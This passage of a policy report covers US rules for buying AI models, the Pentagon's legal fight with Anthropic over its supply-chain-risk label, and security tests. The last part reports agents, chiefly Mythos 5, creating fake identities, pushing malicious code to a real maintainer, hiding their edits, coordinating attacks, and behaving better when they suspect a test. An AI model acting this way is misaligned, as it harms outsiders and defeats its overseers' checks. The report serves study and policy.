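3. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access.

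The order expressly rules out a mandatory license. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, the review will therefore have gaps if major developers decline to take part, few models meet the definition, or 30 days is too short.

A defender choosing a model would learn something from these tests, since a model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender. But the tests measure skill, so a model that has a backdoor or cheats when a task is hard could still score very well. Agencies might look for such faults during the 30 days, though the order doesn't require it. White House officials have also said that the government will review only closed models for security risks, at least for now, according to a New York Times report cited in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*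 (Will, 2026). An agency that downloads an open-weight model may therefore be using one that no one in government has examined under this order.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and complained that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A procurement officer cannot easily hold a supplier to a standard that neither of them may have seen.

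Three days after the order, the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the military and the intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs them to adopt the most advanced models from several vendors and to ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". An agent that ignored instructions would fail that standard if someone detected the behavior. The memorandum gave the agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their procurement processes.

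The memo also forbids vendors to disable a deployed model without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This ban and the use of several vendors both reduce the risk of losing a model that a network depends on, but only using several vendors helps if the government causes the interruption, as it did one week later with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

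### How GSA's clause changed between March and October

GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026. The draft covered both AI that a company supplied to the government and AI that the company only used while doing government work, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). It defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Kramarczyk and Robbins explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the draft prohibited foreign AI components, including open-source data and research. Taken literally, the ban would have covered nearly every model, because American developers also train on foreign text and use methods that foreign researchers have published.

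After strong objections from industry, GSA issued a narrower draft on June 17. Its title referred to safeguarding data within large language models instead of safeguarding AI systems. This second draft drew more than 75 comments, and GSA revised it again.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its ordinary purchasing rules that can apply before formal rulemaking, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product that handles government data, and it overrides any conflicting terms of service.

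The clause no longer applies to AI that a contractor uses only internally. A company could therefore use a model the clause does not cover to help write a security program, then sell that program to the government. The separate clause that enforces exclusion orders would still forbid using DeepSeek for that work, but not other Chinese models.

### What the clause requires

Much of the clause protects data, including the records that agencies put into a model and the answers they get back. It also covers "government usage context", which is information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works, or would let someone infer its nonpublic activities. This category suits cyber defense well, because a supplier that knew only which programs an agency had scanned, and how often, could guess which ones the agency was worried about. Will (2026) reports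 in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that cloud hosts and support companies may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to do their part of the contract.

The clause also sets requirements on the model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Contractors normally have to pass the clause's terms down to subcontractors that handle government data. They do not have to pass down the foreign-control terms for ordinary open-source software or for a "fully open model", whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and training data. This exception does not cover an "open-weight model", whose training data and code remain private.

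GSA evidently treats published training data as a partial substitute for a trusted maker. This is somewhat reasonable, because anyone can search published data for poisoned documents, although the filters in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments were unreliable. Few models would qualify. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, probably would, but DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and OpenAI's gpt-oss would not.

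The rest of the clause deals with how the model behaves:

- The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to give accurate and objective answers, and to acknowledge uncertainty.
- It must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the model more biased, less truthful or worse at its job, or that weakens its guardrails.
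- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed this only until the contractor had fixed the problem.

A supplier can replace a hosted model overnight, a risk that the notice requirement addresses and tests before purchase cannot. The requirement may also apply to a company that follows government advice and quietly gives worse answers to customers it suspects of distilling its model. If one of those customers were an agency, the supplier would probably have to disclose this. But a week is a long time for an agent that acts within seconds. The requirement also depends on the supplier noticing a change and judging it material, so a supplier cannot report a goal that it does not know the model has.

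An agency can suspend a model without proving fault, so it can act after a missed intrusion and investigate later whether the cause was a backdoor, a learned goal or an ordinary error. But the network still needs defending, and an agency with only one supplier will hesitate to suspend its model.

Critics have mostly worried about politics. GSA removed nearly all mention of "unbiased AI principles", a term from a 2025 executive order, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to those principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the term to reject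 suppliers whose views they disliked. That would also harm security, because suppliers who expect mainly political tests will spend less effort on whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a log file.

### Testing at the point of purchase

GSA needs competent testers to use these rights. NIST reports that its testing center, CAISI, has signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support evaluation during procurement for USAi, the platform GSA uses to offer AI models to agencies. This arrangement is sensible because a small agency could not repeat CAISI's hijacking tests, and one central test can serve every buyer.

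A central test provides little evidence of how a model handles one agency's own network, so the agency would still need to run its own tests and repeat them after each notice of a change.

### Who answers for an open-weight model

If a contractor builds a security tool on another company's open-weight model and the model proves faulty, the government has to decide whether the contractor or the model's publisher should have met its requirements. Two large companies gave opposite answers in response to the June draft.

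Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, argued that requirements should not fall on a publisher that never receives government data. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer. A publisher with no government contract cannot promise to protect records it will never see. If contractors had to obtain such promises, they would have to give up open models, including those an agency could run on its own machines, where its data is safest. Nvidia also cited a letter in which more than 230 companies warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

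Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models for government customers, objected to making the platform responsible. The company called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a provider to standards for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

Each company had an interest in its answer, and a government that accepted both arguments would leave nobody responsible for the model. Nvidia's principle is right about confidentiality, because only those who hold data can leak it. It fails for the other risks because backdoors and learned goals come from training, which the author carried out, not the host. A host could protect every record and still run a model that overlooks one kind of intrusion. Only the author knows what data it trained the model on and what behavior it rewarded.

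Binding a model's author is impractical because GSA cannot impose duties on a stranger who posted a file, and an author in China might sign a promise that no American court could enforce. GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle for subcontractors, who now have duties only if they handle government data. Authorship still counts in the foreign-control terms, however. The main contractor, which the government can sue, remains responsible for the whole clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It can scan the weights, test the model, restrict the tool's permissions and choose a better-documented model, but it cannot find out what the author has kept private. A buyer could reasonably ask for those measures by name, since "best efforts" may otherwise amount to a questionnaire.

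### Rules about makers and rules about behavior

| Requirement | Main risk it addresses | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 1512 and 1513 | Theft, tampering and data poisoning | The security of the Pentagon and its suppliers |
| Section 1533 | Poor or unsafe performance | Mainly the model's behavior |
| Section 6601 | Theft or sabotage by foreign states | The security of AI developers and their supply chain |
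| Sections 6602 and 6603 | Poor or unsafe performance; dependence on one supplier | The model's behavior; contract terms |
| Executive order 14409 | Dangerous hacking skill | The model's capability |
| Memorandum 11 | Withdrawal of a model; loss of control over it | The supplier's conduct; the model's behavior |
| GSA's data terms | Exposure of government data | The conduct of whoever handles the data |
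| GSA's foreign-control terms | Foreign influence | The maker |
| GSA's terms on changes, testing and suspension | Harmful changes and unreliable answers | The model's behavior |

The bans on DeepSeek in sections 1532 and 6604 and in the Homeland Security order also depend only on who made the model, as does the power the military uses against suppliers it considers dangerous. The Department of War's rules define supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. That definition covers a planted backdoor but not a goal that a model picked up by accident, however much damage it might do.

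The rules on behavior rely mainly on testing a model's outputs. Section 1533 could go further because its assessments must also cover development documents. The Pentagon could use that requirement to ask suppliers what they rewarded during training, what misbehavior they found in their own audits, and whether later training removed it. A buyer would then know which shortcuts to test for.

### Proposals for fiscal year 2027

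*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would make suppliers report misbehavior directly. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, covers AI models as well as people. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who has access to their weights and training systems, any suspected sabotage, and past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without being told to. They would have to report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and worrying behavior within seven days of finding it material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

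Of these measures, this one targets learned goals most directly, because it would require the people who first see a model misbehave to tell the customer. But the company decides what is material, and a company with a large contract has an obvious reason to delay that decision. The threshold would also exclude small suppliers and any open-weight developer without a Pentagon deal, so an agency using a free model from such a developer would get no reports.

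Congress has another chance to change the rules in the defense act for fiscal year 2027. Basumallik and colleagues note that the drafts include provisions on AI procurement, autonomous weapons and adversaries' AI. According to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's had not advanced beyond the Armed Services Committee. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of it can become law.

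### Britain and the European Union

Britain keeps its rules on suppliers mostly separate from its advice on models. Under the Procurement Act 2023, ministers can put a supplier on a debarment list if they consider it a threat to national security. The British government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, contains 13 principles that apply to suppliers of any nationality. Under the code, developers should publish hashes so that customers can check what they received. Developers and operators should also run their own evaluations of any released model they plan to use, and operators should watch for sudden or gradual changes in its behavior. These measures are closer to what a network defender needs than most of the American rules, but the code is voluntary.

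The European Union began with telecoms, asking member states in its 2020 guidance on 5G networks to judge suppliers partly by how likely a foreign government was to interfere with them. Many states were slow to act on the guidance. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such restrictions binding and extending them to technology supply chains in 18 critical sectors. Like the American exclusion orders, this approach depends on who the supplier is and which government can give it orders.

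The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and resistant to attacks such as data poisoning, wherever their makers come from. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Its preamble adds that components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, the high-risk category that would otherwise best fit a civilian network's defenses. A European agency buying a model to guard its network may therefore face binding rules about the supplier but have to write its own requirements for the model's behavior.

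## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company with a Top Secret clearance, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon acted under two statutes. Within a month of each other, one federal court struck down the designation under the first statute and another upheld it under the second.

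### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, national security customers used a separate set of models, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. That July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited the two uses later in dispute.

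In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit any lawful use.

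Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

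### The designations and their effect

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designations, dated March 3, were narrower, excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work as a contractor or subcontractor. On March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael was both the Pentagon's negotiator and the main author of its case against the company.

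Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with the president's order. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, the Treasury stopped using it, and DHS leaders ordered Anthropic's tools blocked at the department's firewall. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

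In court, the government described a much smaller ban. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Under one of the two designations, they could even use it to write software for a national security system. Permitting this is odd if the government fears sabotage, because a sabotaged model could write a vulnerability into that software.

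Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* pointed out that DeepSeek had no such designation. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2026 defense act had already imposed roughly the same restrictions on DeepSeek as the formal designations imposed on Anthropic. But Hegseth's post went further than any U.S. action against DeepSeek, and the government later conceded that no statute authorized his ban on commercial dealings.

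### Two statutes and two rulings

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
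| What the Secretary must find | The exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Main procedural check | An explanation to Congress of the less intrusive measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the Secretary may delay if the need is urgent |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, August 27, 2026) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026) |

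Section 4713 is part of the 2018 law that DHS used against DeepSeek, but it allows an agency head to act only for that agency. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review such a decision, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

The early rulings also diverged. On March 26 Judge Lin blocked the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's post. She wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the government had never before applied the label to a domestic company. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic,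 and it reaffirmed the designation on June 3, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

In her final ruling, Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon also skipped the statute's safeguards. Hegseth asserted that nothing less intrusive would work, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered an alternative. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence should write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead. He attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as evidence that the government was punishing the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic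 due process by acting before giving notice. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic had argued that section 4713 also requires ill intent. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority rejected this argument because neither "manipulate" nor "deny" requires a bad motive. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. The question was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

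The majority then readily found a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. The majority rejected the free speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not on the company's opinions. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

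Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, along with the law's history, to mean that the law targets "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the split, but the two courts also viewed the same events differently. Lin found that one set of refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation involved a conversation with a contractor in which an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told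 the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These details make the incidents look minor, but they mattered less to the majority, which gave the Pentagon more deference and did not require proof of bad faith.

The majority's position makes practical sense, because a model's refusal to write an exploit while a defender is trying to confirm a flaw causes the same delay whatever the developer's motive. But commercial developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so a test that ignores motive could cover almost any of them. The supply-chain-risk label would then be very weak evidence that a particular supplier is dangerous.

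On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favorable to the executive branch.

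### What a supplier can do after delivery

A supplier has the most control over a hosted model. It can replace the weights, tighten the filters, change the standing instructions, read what customers send and close their accounts. Customers may notice only that the answers have changed or have stopped, as happened when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

Anthropic has far less control over Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and then cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene. The weights stay fixed until someone installs a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test first.

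Anthropic could still alter the weights before delivery or decline to supply the next version. Models now improve so quickly that a copy that isn't updated would soon fall behind the ones attackers use, so withholding upgrades would gradually have much the same effect as withdrawing the model. The Pentagon must also trust any cloud company that runs the model, since that company controls the machines.

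A customer that receives a model's weights is in much the same position as one that downloads an open-weight model, and can even retrain the model to remove refusals. A license may forbid this, but the supplier would have to enforce it in court. Companies that sell closed models have reason to avoid selling the weights, because a single leaked copy would let anyone run the model.

### Control, contract terms and trained values

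Michael's four-page memo of March 2 combined several objections that need different remedies. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". This would be a serious danger with a hosted model, but Claude Gov does not work that way. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from model updates, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

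The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic would deliver a poisoned update. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it beforehand. Those tests protect the Pentagon less than her ruling suggests, because they can miss a well-made backdoor. But the government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore rested on distrust of the company.

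The contract terms were a separate matter, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems. Michael wrote that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied under oath that the company had ever wanted such a role. She produced contract language it had offered, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, that disclaimed any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

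Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, a move Anthropic had offered to help with, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk. An early analysis in Lawfare similarly granted that Claude raised some concerns about reliability but found serious legal problems with the designation.

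The objection to Claude's values is the hardest to settle by contract. In the same March memo, Michael, in effect the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Government lawyers later said that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Anthropic is open about training values into Claude. The D.C. Circuit describes the company's "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. But nobody can confirm by reading the model's weights that Claude learned those principles and no others.

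The case mostly concerned values that a developer chose, which are different from goals that nobody chose. At the May hearing, the judges moved toward the second issue. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to every large language model. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with a competitor's model, the new supplier will accept its terms, but the model's learned goals will be just as hard to inspect.

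### Cyber defenders kept using Anthropic's models

On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cyber work. It briefed senior officials and gave government partners access. Ten days later, Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration. Judge Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Unnamed sources told Reuters that CISA, whose parent department had moved to block Claude in March, also began running Mythos on federal code. By then, Lin's injunction had suspended the president's ban.

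The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was excluding Anthropic under section 4713 at the time. The agency's work with Anthropic may have been legally compatible with the exclusion, since Anthropic gave national security customers some of its help free and the Pentagon's 180-day removal period ran until September 1. The two are harder to reconcile as judgments about risk. Lin noted that the government had not explained why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable danger.

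Possible explanations are that officials never really feared sabotage, that cyber defenders thought Mythos was worth the risk, or that different parts of the government disagreed. A distrusted supplier's model also poses less risk when searching code for flaws than when running a live network, but the designation did not distinguish between these uses.

### Allied governments and American models

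Allied governments depend on the same companies but have less power over them. The Pentagon could test its own copy of Claude, negotiate its terms and threaten to compel supply. Washington's June order cutting off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also applied to allies. Australian agencies later regained access only to Fable, so an ally's access to the strongest security model still depended on others.

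The June presidential memorandum's ban on disabling deployed models covers only American military and intelligence agencies. A foreign ministry that wrote the same ban into its own contract would gain little protection, because an American company would still have to obey a US government order to disable the model.

An ally that adopted the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could find that nearly every American host was a supply-chain risk, because any of them might "deny" the ally its product, whatever the motive. The case against Kaspersky likewise rested on what a supplier's government could make it do. Sabotage is much less likely here because the United States is a friend, but that friendship did not prevent the interruption in June.

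Some governments are working on alternatives. South Korea's competition to develop a national model would give it a supplier subject to its own laws. Other allies could turn to open-weight models, though several of the strongest are Chinese. An American one such as gpt-oss would avoid dependence on both Beijing and an American host, but gpt-oss is older and weaker.

An ally could use the best American model while it has access and keep a tested open-weight model on its own machines as a fallback. Judging by the British pilot's results, this might cost little for scanning code. Replacing an agent that operates a live network would be harder, because the replacement would need its own permissions and safety tests, and the defender would have to arrange both before losing access to the original.

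## Misconduct by models from trusted suppliers

During security tests in 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organizations unconnected to the tests. Both suppliers are American, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the models or planted a backdoor in them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, not these attacks.

### The British test of Mythos 5

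The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skills on simulated networks. An agent gets a challenge, such as retrieving protected data, and works on it alone over many steps. In July, AISI ran one such evaluation 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see the most each model could do.

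On July 28, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour and reviewed every run. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

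In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

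AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which fairly describes its responsibility. But the faulty prompt only partly explains the misconduct, because agents also misbehaved, without being asked to deceive anyone, in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

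### Replaying the attack

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them. If it sincerely believed this, the incident was mostly a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation at AISI by replaying the run (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the internet's responses. In others they stopped it and asked it about the maintainer.

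After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

The model could therefore recognize the harm when asked about it and still go ahead during a task. Five of the six other models in the main comparison often did the same. The gap between the models' answers and their actions varied with the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. But the result should worry any agency that plans to screen a model by interviewing it, since Mythos 5 could have passed the interview.

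The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of real programmers keep. Another was that dates on the network were in 2026, which was the actual year. All of these errors supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

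Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the job, but they had no access to Anthropic's training records and present this as a hypothesis. If they are right, the model had learned to value completing tasks too highly. That is a much more ordinary motive than hostility to software maintainers, and probably a more common one.

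### How newer models compared

The AISI team then built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent could attack an outsider. They ran each challenge several times with most of the models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
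| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because it stopped only at practical obstacles, and a model that does so may attack once it is skilled enough to get past them. Opus 4.8's score may be too low because the model ran out of working memory in about three quarters of its runs.

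Anthropic's later models appeared to behave far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may not do so on a real network, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

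Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet, believing nobody could get hurt. Its attacks still broke the limits of its task, and a model can be wrong about being in a simulation, as Mythos 5 was.

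In a simulation that Anthropic built, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. AISI's test had found a rate of 1 percent or less for the two newer models. Much of the difference may be because the models could not solve Anthropic's challenge without leaving its stated scope. An agency cannot assume that the rates from either test apply to its own network.

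### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the other major incident, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face. They coordinated the attack on a shared message board that nobody had authorized, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an AI evaluation group, and two of its staff members wrote the report with a contractor for Redwood Research, a safety organization. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the attack among several incidents in which developers or testers had asked models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

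Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anyone judging the two models by country of origin would have expected the American one to help the defender.

Anthropic also found four incidents in its own testing, separate from the British one. In each case, the company had told Claude it had no internet access, but a contractor's faulty set-up had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

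The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases and no goal beyond the assigned task. By contrast, an agent in the British incident disguised what it had done.

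*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes three more similar incidents in October. Agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach private data.

Most of these models were working on hacking exercises without their usual filters, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found nothing else as serious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models acting as coding assistants in an AI company and confirmed no sabotage. However, defending a network resembles the hacking exercises more than office work does. A defensive agent works for hours on hard security problems with wide permissions, and its owner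 may have asked for weaker filters so that it can handle malware.

### A Chinese model that considered its own training

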